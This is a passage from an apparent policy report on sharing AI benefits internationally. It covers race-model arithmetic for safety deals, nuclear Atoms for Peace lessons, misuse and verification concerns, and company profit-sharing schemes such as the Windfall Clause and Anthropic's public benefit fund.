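Fear of losing makes a deal more attractive. Subtracting L from both sides gives a shorter condition for racing: p(V − L) − c > q(s − L). If losing would be a disaster worth −50, the lagging state should accept the share of 20 as long as the chance of receiving it is above about 36%. As the loss gets worse, that threshold falls towards 20%, the state's chance of winning the race. A state that dreads losing should therefore mainly compare its own chance of winning with the chance that the leader will keep its word. But a leader that would treat the loser so badly is also less likely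 to keep its word.

The calculation also helps sponsors choose recipients. If the loser gets nothing, a state with less than a 5% chance of winning wouldn't race, because its expected winnings wouldn't cover the cost. Paying it not to race would achieve nothing, though the sponsor might still want it to adopt safety rules. And if sponsors pay only the states that look dangerous, others may start AI projects to be paid to stop. A sponsor could reduce this incentive by basing payments on what each country had built by a past date, and by giving something to countries that never raced.

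### What race models add

The formula leaves out accidents, which could make racing much less attractive. If racing in the example also brought a 15% chance of a disaster in which the lagging state lost 100, the value of racing to that state would fall from 15 to zero. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a well-known model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, shows how competitors may neglect safety to win despite such risks. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build on that model but allow the loss from a catastrophe to exceed the gain from winning. They find that pausing can then be in each state's own interest.

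In one model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both. The "winner's advantage" ranges from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. A credible promise to share benefits would lower this advantage.

Suppose, in their model, that the leader has an 80% chance of winning if both states race or both pause, that uncertainty about the technology is low (0.1 on the model's scale), and that the harm from a catastrophe is 2.5 times the benefit of a safe win. Both states race if the winner keeps all the benefit, and both pause if the loser is certain to receive 30% of it. But if the leader trusts the promise of a 30% share while the lagging state sees only a 50% chance of receiving it, the leader pauses and the lagging state races, raising its chance of winning from 20% to 53%.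 A promise that the leader believes and its rival doubts could therefore leave the leader worse off than it expects.

These results depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows. The model also assumes a single decision, two unified governments and a race that ends when one of them wins. Roussel and colleagues expect extra competitors to make a pause harder to sustain.

Whether sharing technology itself reduces danger depends on how hostile the rivals are and how far one lags behind the other. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or far behind, doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it catch up would add to the danger. A very hostile state that is fairly close behind may cut corners to win, and the risk falls if it draws level. The case for sharing technology is therefore strongest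 when the rival is very hostile and fairly close behind, although this is the rival a leader would least like to help.

The same paper suggests caution about sharing safety methods. If a method makes a dangerous system somewhat safer, a state that had been holding back may deploy the system, which can raise the total risk. The danger is greatest when the method removes only a small part of the risk. A sponsor could share the method on condition that the recipient keeps its existing limits on deployment.

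*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the concern about states that are close behind, as it found that falling behind led players to take more risks. In each round, players chose between a safe move of 1 step, which lost them 1 point, and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Games lasted nine rounds on average, and a player two steps behind a safe rival could draw level by making four unsafe moves. The final prize was 100 points, compared with 4 points at stake in each round, so the result is more informative about contests where winning matters enormously than about milder ones.

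A lagging state also has reason to care how long the leader spends on safety. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a follower that gets a share of the prize if the technology works safely, while a failure hurts everyone. With a prize of 100, a 20% share and a loss of 100 for each side in a disaster, the follower gains 8 on average if the chance of safety is 90%, but loses 4 on average if the chance is 80%. A government negotiating for a share should therefore also ask for a say in the leader's testing.

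*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) explains why cash payments from a leading state to a lagging one may not sustain an agreement to stop racing. If the leader pays all at once, the lagging state can take the money and resume racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop paying once it is too far ahead for anyone to catch. The lagging state foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing some technology can work better because it keeps the lagging state capable of resuming the race, so the leader still has a reason to honour the agreement.

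This advantage comes from the same effect that made technology sharing look dangerous in the simple calculation. The recipient has to remain strong enough to punish a broken promise without becoming so strong that it would rather race. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, a bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the gap between the United States and China at about seven months, but nobody knows whether that is in the range where a bargain works.

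### What happened with nuclear technology

President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. The United States then helped other countries with research reactors, fuel and training, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later provided assistance and inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made the bargain more explicit. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, while Article IV recognised every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose.

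Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the early 1960s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, but so are American security guarantees, pressure from the superpowers and the cost of building a bomb. The number of nuclear states alone doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

Peaceful nuclear assistance sometimes contributed to weapons. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the case is stronger evidence against sharing on loose terms than against the treaty.

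*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) used data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and found that countries that received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Civilian projects train engineers and provide equipment that a government can later use for a bomb, which makes a weapons programme look cheaper and more likely to succeed. However, countries that already want a bomb may also seek more civilian help, which could explain part of the pattern.

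Other researchers dispute how far the danger extends. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) links the danger to more sensitive kinds of help, such as weapon designs, bomb material, and plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons. Such programmes add technical capacity, but they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give a government more to lose from sanctions.

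These findings can be reconciled, because civilian nuclear help gives a country both the means to build a weapon and a reason not to. Which effect is stronger depends on what the supplier provides and whether it can later stop providing it. A power station that needs foreign fuel every year gives the supplier continuing influence. An enrichment plant reduces that influence, because the recipient can make its own fuel and perhaps bomb material. For AI, hosted access to a model is more like the fuel, while a large cluster of chips under the recipient's control is closer to the enrichment plant.

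The nuclear comparison has limits. O'Keefe points out that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them would block more of those uses. Nuclear inspections also took decades to develop. O'Keefe acknowledges that some developing countries think the nuclear assistance they received fell short of what was promised, so governments would have reason to be wary of a similar promise about AI.

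### Misuse of shared systems

Even if no government races, sharing can give more people and states access to dangerous tools. Dennis and colleagues worry about surveillance by governments and about states or terrorists using AI to develop weapons, including biological ones. The harm could cross borders and be worst in poorer countries, which have fewer resources to respond to an attack or an epidemic. A development sponsor therefore has as much reason to worry about misuse as a security sponsor does.

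The sponsor should count only the danger that its programme adds. Refusing a clinic access to a model weaker than Kimi K3 would do almost nothing to stop hackers, because anyone can already download Kimi K3. Giving away an unprotected copy of a leading American model could add a lot of danger, because those models got much further in the simulated network attack described earlier.

The sponsor can also reduce the risk of theft and misuse by giving governments remote access to a restricted model instead of copies. Suppose it gives copies to 50 governments, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing its copy to thieves. The chance that at least one copy leaks within a year is about 40%. If the sponsor keeps the model on its own computers, thieves have far fewer places to attack, and the sponsor can block dangerous requests and update the safeguards.

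Remote access isn't completely safe, because users can train an imitation on a model's answers, as Ho and colleagues note. A sponsor can reduce the risk further by limiting how much each user may request, offering an older model, or sharing a specialised tool instead of a general one. Software that detects disease outbreaks in hospital records, for example, is much less useful to an attacker than a model that can answer any question about biology, but it is also less useful to everyone else. Dennis and colleagues doubt that it will always be practical to remove the dangerous abilities while keeping the valuable ones.

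Sharing compute raises different problems, because the sponsor may not know what the recipient will build. A cloud provider can check whether a customer's activity looks like a large training run. For chips that the recipient holds, engineers have proposed hardware that would restrict certain uses, but Dennis and colleagues say it still needs substantial research. Until such controls work, chips are a poor choice of benefit to give a rival early in a safety agreement.

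### A deal that rivals could keep

A sponsor seeking safety commitments should usually share the use of AI before the means to build it. It might begin with medical and educational services, defensive software and remote access to tested models. These can be valuable to a lagging state without greatly improving its chance of winning a race. O'Keefe's test is whether a recipient could leave the agreement and keep assets that help it build dangerous systems. If so, the sponsor should delay or omit that part of the offer.

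A lagging state may place little value on a promise of remote access, because the leader can switch it off. The agreement should therefore also include things the leader can't take back, such as cash, trained staff or equipment for hospitals and power grids. It could also include a share of AI profits, if that promise is legally binding.

Each side then has to check that the other is complying. Scholefield and colleagues review methods that include reports of chip sales, satellite and infrared images of data centres, records of electricity use, and inspections at short notice. Most proposals they cover would apply special rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The proposed limits range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, and none would stay appropriate for long. At the pace of efficiency gains given earlier, a limit left unchanged for a year would come to allow a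 model that would have needed 2.8 times the limit when it was set.

Stafford and Trager also find that imperfect inspections can be enough to deter cheating. In the earlier example, accepting the share was worth 18 to the lagging state. Suppose it could also run a secret project that cost 5 and had a 10% chance of winning the prize of 100. Cheating would then be worth 23 if there were no risk of discovery. But if discovery meant losing both the share and the prize, inspectors would need only about an 18% chance of catching the project to make cheating no better than complying.

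Evenly matched rivals need much better monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower that each do best by advancing while the other pauses. Inspectors must discover a secret advance before it is complete, because even an accurate report can't undo it afterwards. As an illustration, an unanswered advance might be worth 100, mutual restraint 60 and an open race 40. If timely discovery turns a secret advance into an open race, then removing the incentive to cheat requires at least a two-thirds chance of finding the advance in time.

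Inspections can speed up a race by revealing how close the competitors are. Two states may both hurry if they learn they are level, though they may relax if they learn they are far apart. Inspectors could limit this problem by reporting only whether a state has followed the rules and keeping details of its progress secret.

Releasing benefits in stages limits what either side can lose. If the leader delivers the whole package at once, the lagging state can then leave the agreement. Delivering it in ten equal parts, with an inspection before each, ensures that neither side ever has more than a tenth of the package at risk. An agreement might start with remote access and medical tools, add reserved computing capacity after a year of clean inspections, and consider chips only if hardware controls have proved reliable. The lagging state could similarly start by halting its most advanced project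 without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the leader stopped delivering.

Staging becomes less effective near the end, when few benefits remain and the leader may be too far ahead to fear a renewed race. The leader therefore needs to accept a large penalty for breaking its promise from the beginning. It could deposit money with a neutral institution that would pay the other state if the benefits stopped. If the leader would save 20 by breaking its promise and expects to lose only 5 from damage to its reputation, the deposit has to exceed 15. Some proposals go further by letting each signatory hold a key that can halt the others' AI infrastructure. Finke assumes that no such system exists yet, which would leave reputation as the main reason for great powers to comply.

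Even a large deposit might not restrain a state that expected AI to give it overwhelming military power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this problem. A leading state knows whether it would respect its rival's sovereignty after gaining such an advantage, but the rival doesn't, and may attack first out of fear. The leader can signal restraint before the rival decides, but the signal is convincing only if a state with aggressive plans would lose too much by imitating it. Letting foreign inspectors into military AI projects might qualify, because an aggressive state would have more to hide, but donating medical software wouldn't, because an aggressive state could easily do it too.

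The agreement also needs rules for leaving. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. For a limit on AI training, Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax the rules. A state could leave earlier only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the remaining members would have some time to respond to a new competitor. The leader should have to give the same notice before cutting off the benefits, so that it couldn't use a sudden shutdown to win an unrelated argument.

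## Designing profit shares and company pledges

Some philosophers hold that AI companies owe the rest of the world a share of what they make. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, by Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from a technology that transforms many parts of life and creates great value. The claim is to an actual benefit, such as money or a working service, so the chance to buy a service may not satisfy it. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would owe these benefits if the argument is right.

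A designer who accepts this view needs to know who can claim and for how long. The paper gives five arguments, and they lead to different answers.

### Five arguments for a duty to share

The human rights argument starts from people's rights to food, health care and education, which nobody can now provide on a large scale without technology. If AI is the best practical way to meet one of these rights, people whose right is unmet have a claim to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that AI isn't yet necessary in most cases. They add that sharing technology can avoid the political distortions of foreign aid, but existing AI programmes tie sales and favour certain countries, which suggests otherwise. Under this argument, people should get whatever best meets their needs, even if that is a vaccine rather than AI, and they have no further claim once those needs are met.

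According to the argument from beneficence, people who can do great good with little sacrifice ought to do it. In 1959, Volvo let other carmakers use its new seat belt without paying royalties, and the design has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Critics object that advanced AI is extremely expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that even a large cost may be small compared with the gains, though some philosophers think a big enough sacrifice excuses anyone from the duty. The reply is stronger for downloadable models than for chips, because sharing a model with one more country costs almost nothing.

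A third argument is that lucky people should help to even out unequal chances in life. Nobody chooses where to be born, yet a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a high-income country. A critic could agree that this difference is unfair and still deny that a company has to correct something it didn't cause. The paper doesn't decisively answer this objection. The argument also applies to fortunes made from oil or shipping, so it supports redistribution in general at least as well as it supports sharing AI.

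The argument from shared knowledge is more specific to AI. Developers build on centuries of mathematics and on text that millions of people wrote. AI companies collect this knowledge on an industrial scale to sell products, so they aren't covered by the philosopher Robert Nozick's argument that people who passively receive a public benefit don't have to pay for it. The argument from shared knowledge also covers people who contribute today, such as miners and teachers. It is harder to show that a young child on a remote island has contributed anything. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can separate the contributions, so the practical way to repay every contributor is to pay everyone.

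*Democratising AI* (2023) similarly treats profit sharing as compensation for the labour and creativity behind AI, but leaves open how people should be paid while a trained model keeps earning money. Royalties proportional to each person's contribution would probably favour rich countries, which have produced much of the text on the internet. Equal payments would avoid this.

Finally, the argument from economic justice is that countries trade under rules they can't easily escape, some of which protect industries in rich countries at poorer countries' expense. On this view, companies that profit from the system should help to repair it, even if they didn't write the rules. Money can compensate people harmed by a trade rule, but the rule will go on harming them until governments change it.

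| Argument | Who has the strongest claim | When the claim ends | Design it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | People who lack essentials | When their needs are met | Targeted help that recipients eventually leave |
| Beneficence | Whoever would gain most for a given cost | When further sharing costs too much for the good it does | Tools that are cheap to share |
| Luck of birth | People with the worst prospects at birth | When birthplace no longer shapes life chances | Long-term transfers to poorer countries |
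| Shared knowledge | Everyone, perhaps with more for large contributors | Never, as long as companies profit from common knowledge | A permanent dividend |
| Economic justice | People whom global rules put at a disadvantage | When the rules are fair | Compensation, along with reform of the rules |

These differences would matter if, for example, Vietnam ended severe poverty. A programme based on human rights could then close its office there, but a dividend based on shared knowledge would continue to pay people in Vietnam, as well as people in rich countries such as Sweden.

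None of the arguments establishes how much companies should share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think inventors may deserve a larger share than others, and reject only the idea that inventors may keep everything. They also accept that ordinary markets can sometimes fulfil the duty to share. A company could therefore say that it already fulfils this duty by offering a free chatbot. This is a fair answer for people who can use the chatbot, but not for those without reliable internet access.

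### What companies gain from sharing

Several AI companies promised to benefit everyone long before they had much to share. Google DeepMind's mission is to ensure that AI benefits everyone. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic's first certificate of incorporation, from 2021, stated that the company would develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are allowed to weigh this purpose against shareholders' financial interests. But Dennis and colleagues point out that this structure doesn't require the company to distribute any profits.

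Generosity can also help a company hire people. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) cites a study that found companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. Other differences between the companies may explain part of that gap. Still, AI researchers are paid so much that even a much smaller effect would be valuable.

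Companies may also share profits to discourage governments from taking them. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made a fortune from uranium while the United States was developing the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth $22 million to $109 million in 2015 money for social welfare. The governor refused it because accepting would have drawn attention to how large the profits were.

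A company usually gains goodwill when it announces a promise, before it has to pay. A company that wants goodwill therefore has reason to announce the promise early and delay payment. A government or charity negotiating with it should ask for binding terms before the announcement, when the company most wants the credit.

### Country-based prices and free offers

In January 2025, ChatGPT's main paid plan cost $20 a month everywhere. A year's subscription would have cost about a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. Dennis and colleagues noted at the time that no leading developer varied its prices by country.

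That changed within months. In August 2025, OpenAI launched a plan called ChatGPT Go in India for 399 rupees a month (under $5), about a fifth of the price of its standard paid plan there. In November it began giving new Indian subscribers a free year. Google offered its own paid plan free for 18 months to customers of Jio, India's largest mobile network. OpenAI made Go available worldwide in January 2026, at $8 a month in the United States.

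A lower price can be more profitable. Suppose 1 million Indians would pay $20 a month for an AI service, 10 million would pay $5, and serving each customer costs $2. The company would make $18 million a month at the higher price and $30 million at the lower one. If serving each customer cost $4, it would make $16 million at the higher price and $10 million at the lower one. The discount would then be a gift unless the company made up the difference later, for example through loyal customers or advertising.

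Offers of a free year fit the loyalty explanation well, because customers who get used to a service may start paying when the offer ends. Dennis and colleagues suggest that companies may already be charging less than their costs to gain users, which would leave little room for further cuts. They also mention charging customers in rich countries more to pay for discounts elsewhere. This would be hard to maintain, since those customers could switch to a competitor or use software that makes them appear to be in a country with lower prices.

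A discount that makes money for the company can still help people. A development agency would want to check whether the discount brings benefits that would not have happened without it, and what the price will be once the promotion ends. The agency could offer to pay for the least profitable users, such as rural schools, in return for the company guaranteeing the price for several years.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) acknowledges that the company's discounts for non-profits and scientific institutions have both public benefit and "for-profit value", so Anthropic treats them as part of its business. It uses a separate fund for larger gifts.

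### The Windfall Clause

Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, a company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. It would sign before it had a serious prospect of such profits, and the other party would be an organisation responsible for distributing the money. The clause is meant to be much harder to escape than a discount, which a company can end whenever it likes.

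The payment depends on the company's annual pre-tax profits as a share of world output. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. The table applies the paper's example schedule to a company with profits of $3 trillion in a world economy of $120 trillion.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
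| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,800 billion | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would pay about $371 billion, or 12% of its profits. That is about $45 for each person in the world.

No AI developer is close to paying this much. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above the lowest bracket. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the company's stock-market filing. Even if all of that were profit, Anthropic would need to earn about 15 times as much before the 1% rate applied.

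The schedule would also miss a windfall divided among many companies. If 20 companies each made $110 billion in profit, they would owe nothing, while a single company making the same $2.2 trillion total would owe $211 billion. A version meant for a competitive industry would need a lower threshold, or one based on the industry's combined profits.

Early signing matters because the promise gets more expensive as success becomes more likely. In the original paper's example, a company has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise would cost about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. If a board instead thought its company had a 10% chance of owing $371 billion a year from 2036, signing would cost about $130 billion by the same method, or 200 times as much.

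That difference also affects whether directors may sign. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors can make donations that they reasonably believe will help the company. Courts have used the tax-deduction limit of 10% of annual taxable income as a guide to how much is reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should consider the expected cost when the company signs, even if the eventual payment is far larger. They compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were worth little then but eventually gained him over $5 billion. The comparison works for a promise made early, while the expected cost is low, but would be less reassuring to a board that expected to pay soon.

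A company that had signed might still try to avoid paying. The contract could count the whole group's earnings, so that moving profits to a subsidiary wouldn't reduce what the company owed. Selling the AI business wouldn't reduce it much, since the sale price would count as profit. It would be harder to deal with a company that spends its income on growth and reports little profit for years. Mowshowitz reports, for example, that Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. To cover this case, the contract could require the company to hand over shares when its market value passes a set level.

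Some critics would prefer a tax. In an earlier paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) accept that taxation might be better overall, but point out that a company can agree to the clause without the political majority a tax needs. Money from the clause could also go abroad more easily than tax revenue. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, so a new tax on AI profits might do little for people outside the country that collected it.

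### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI capped investors' returns with a similar aim, and any excess was to go to its non-profit parent. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. This limit was generous when few people expected the company to reach it, but it became an obstacle once OpenAI needed far more money from investors who wanted ordinary shares.

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the restructured company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It also kept the power to appoint the company's board.

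The value of this exchange to the public depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The non-profit now gets more from moderate success, but much less from the extreme success that the cap was designed for. Suppose investors' returns had been capped at a total of $500 billion. If OpenAI produced $600 billion for its owners, the cap would have left $100 billion for the non-profit, whereas a 26% stake would give it $156 billion. If OpenAI produced $2 trillion, the cap would have left $1.5 trillion, whereas the stake would give $520 billion.

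OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control of the company, which might have left the public with less, but it abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. These officials had influence because the law protects charities' assets. A company that wants others to trust its promise could give shares to an independent charity, so that a public official has the power to object if the company later changes its mind.

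### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If the board added shares after the first such rise, the fund's value would roughly double, because its stake would grow from 5% to 7% and the share price would be 50% higher. This arrangement resembles the share-based version of the Windfall Clause, except that the board can decide not to add anything.

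*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the fund held 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says it chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, which might include direct payments to particular groups. This flexibility could be useful if AI suddenly put many people out of work. But Anthropic still controls the money and has announced no timetable for spending it.

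Employees have pledged shares too, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give. Canelakes cites an estimate that the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were worth $156 billion at a price of about $95 a share. At the closing price four days later, they were worth $144 billion, and a clinic abroad couldn't plan around a promise whose value falls that quickly.

The seven founders' pledges are the least certain. The founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares. The pledged shares were worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) and $112 billion at the price in the November stock-market listing. In its filing, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't settled when they will give, how much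 at a time or to whom, and most of their shares can't be sold for up to a year after the listing. They could make the promise firmer by transferring some shares irrevocably as soon as the rules allow.

The founders can give the money away without losing control of the company. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the filing creates five classes of shares, and the public can buy only one of them. A special class gives the founders their power. Mowshowitz expects them to run the company indefinitely, and notes that they and the employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. Founders who keep control can defend a giving programme against impatient shareholders, but they can also decide to end it.

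Protections for a company's mission can fail when they become expensive. After Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company had an independent board to guard its social mission. Fortune (2026) reports that Unilever removed the brand's chief executive after a series of political disputes and later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the company. The board could then no longer impose costs on Unilever.

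Little of Anthropic's giving so far is clearly international. For example, the company has pledged $50 million for non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to local groups such as a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. These may be good causes, but they don't help people in countries such as Ethiopia. A pledge to benefit humanity should therefore specify a minimum share to be spent outside the company's home country.

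### Public funds that hold AI shares

Governments can buy shares in companies rather than wait for companies to give them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund already owns stakes in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, but it invests for present and future Norwegians. Dennis and colleagues discuss an international version, in which a public body would buy shares across the AI industry and distribute the dividends to people in many countries.

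Such a fund would need to be enormous to make much difference to everyone. Buying $100 billion of shares and paying out 4% of their value each year would give each person in the world about 50 cents a year. The same money could do more good now if it went to people in severe poverty. Donated shares are much more attractive, because recipients get the original value as well as any growth.

Shares could be more useful as insurance for a country whose jobs AI threatens. Suppose a country that relies on call centres fears losing $1 billion a year in export earnings. If the shares paid out 4% of their value a year, it would need $25 billion of them to replace that income. If AI shares tripled in value in that scenario, the country could insure itself by buying about $8.3 billion of them today.

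However, this insurance might fail when the country needs it. Free open-weight models could replace call-centre workers without making any AI company very profitable, and the country would lose both its exports and its investment. Many poor countries also couldn't afford the shares. A government that owned a large stake might hesitate to regulate the companies, so a separate body should manage the investments.

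### Who should receive the money

The rule for dividing a payment can matter more than its size. If the $371 billion from the Windfall Clause example were split equally among the 193 UN members, each would receive about $1.9 billion, or roughly $190,000 per person in Tuvalu and $1.30 per person in India. Equal shares per country might win votes at the UN, but none of the five moral arguments supports them well.

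An equal payment to every person fits the argument from shared knowledge, while the human rights argument supports giving priority to the poorest. If only people in extreme poverty, a tenth of the world's population, were eligible, each would get around $450 a year. They would be hard to find, however, whereas an equal payment requires only a way to stop anyone collecting twice.

The cost of each transfer also affects the design. If it cost 50 cents to send money to someone's phone, a single yearly payment of $45 would lose about 1% of its value, and splitting it into twelve monthly payments would raise the loss to about 13%. Monthly payments may help people who find it hard to save, but for small sums a yearly payment is probably better.

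Sponsors also have to choose between paying people and paying their governments. A payment of $45 to each Ethiopian, about two weeks' average income, would total about $6 billion. Their government could spend it on power lines that no household could buy, or politicians could waste it. Dennis and colleagues warn that outsiders who pay individuals directly may be interfering in a country's decisions about its own resources. One compromise would be to pay most of the money to individuals and let national parliaments bid for the rest with published plans.

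Whoever distributes the money will need rules that recipients can enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring at least two people to approve each transaction, rewarding whistleblowers who expose mismanagement, and letting the public elect some of the decision-makers. They also raise the possibility of giving individuals the right to challenge the fund in court. Companies might refuse to sign unless they have some influence over spending, but a company that could choose the recipients could use the money to win customers.

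The distributor should also save some of the money in good years. If the company's profits fell by 60%, from $3 trillion to $1.2 trillion, its payment would drop from $371 billion to $10.8 billion, because the 20% rate would no longer apply to any of its profits. The equal payment to each person would fall from $45 to about $1.30. A fund that paid out only a small part of its savings each year could keep payments much steadier, though the first recipients would get less.

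## Combining motives in one programme

A large programme often needs money from sponsors who want different things. Suppose a development agency, a foundation that supports local AI industries and a foreign ministry set up a joint fund of $100 million for three invented countries. Arvania is very poor, and few of its clinics have reliable power. Belmora is a middle-income country with dozens of young AI companies. Costrava is richer, and smugglers move chips through its port. Deciding alone, each sponsor would divide the money as follows.

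| Rule ($ million) | Arvania | Belmora | Costrava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need (the agency) | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Local AI developers (the foundation) | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| Alliance (the ministry) | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Amount on which all three agree | 0 | 20 | 20 |

All three sponsors agree on only $40 million of the spending. Two sponsors agree on a further $20 million, because the agency and the foundation would both give Arvania $10 million, and the foundation and the ministry would both give Belmora an extra $10 million. At most one sponsor would support any given use of the remaining $40 million.

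This means any compromise has a minimum cost. A dollar is misplaced, from one sponsor's point of view, if it goes to a country that already has as much as that sponsor would have given it. However the three sponsors divide the fund, their misplaced dollars add up to at least $100 million, so bargaining mainly determines which of them bear the loss.

| Compromise (Arvania / Belmora / Costrava) | Agency's loss | Foundation's loss | Ministry's loss |
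|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 10 / 70 / 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 23 / 40 / 37 (the average) | 37 | 30 | 33 |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The average looks fairest, though each funder gives something up. The agency loses $37 million for Arvania, enough to equip about 370 clinics at $100,000 each. The foundation loses $30 million for Belmora's developers, and the ministry loses $33 million meant to gain influence in Costrava. The three would have got the same result if each had spent a third of the money separately. A joint fund therefore needs some other advantage, such as buying in bulk or sparing recipients two extra sets of paperwork.

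An average can also be too low to achieve anything for a sponsor. If Costrava will inspect chip shipments only in return for $50 million, $37 million buys the ministry no inspections. The last compromise in the table would solve this, at an extra cost of $3 million to the agency and $10 million to the foundation. The ministry could reasonably offer to pay the fund's running costs in exchange.

### Where the motives clash

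Even if sponsors agreed on a country, each would still want a different form of help there, under different control, as with the 10,000 chips imagined earlier.

The sharpest disagreement is over access that the sponsor can withdraw. Dennis and colleagues note that the leverage that worries supporters of self-determination may appeal to sponsors with geopolitical aims. No contract can fully satisfy both groups, but a programme can offer different services on different terms. Belmora's clinics could run on a model that Belmora holds, while the ministry pays for hosted access to a stronger model for research. If the ministry cut off the hosted model, researchers would lose it but patients would still get care. The ministry would keep some influence, though much less than if the clinics depended on the hosted model.

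Conditions can also leave recipients owning hardware that they can't use freely. A safety sponsor, for example, may want monitoring built into the chips it gives away, so that outsiders can see what runs on them. Dennis and colleagues cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning, because the restrictions that made it useful also entrenched an inequality between states with and without nuclear weapons, which has caused growing resentment. Monitoring is easier to accept if the sponsor's own data centres are monitored too.

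Delivering benefits quickly often conflicts with building local capacity. In Frazier, Manning and Patja's podcast episode *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (2024), Frazier asks whether engineers would appear in Uruguay if someone sent it a large amount of compute. They probably wouldn't, so a sponsor in a hurry will hire foreigners. A foreign contractor might, for example, be able to open a medical advice line in 6 months, while a local team would need 30. If the line helped 100,000 people a month, waiting for the local team would mean 2.4 million fewer consultations. A development agency would find that hard to justify, whereas a sponsor concerned with self-determination might fear that the contractor would never leave. The two sponsors could hire the contractor for the first 30 months and withhold part of its fee until local staff had run the line alone for three months.

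Influence becomes coercion when a recipient gives in to demands it would have rejected at the outset. In the earlier example of rival American and Chinese packages, the country would at first accept political demands costing it up to $20 million a year, but it would accept up to $70 million once leaving would cost it $50 million. Any demand between those figures exploits the dependence the programme created. The sponsor may not have planned this, since a later government can inherit the leverage and use it differently.

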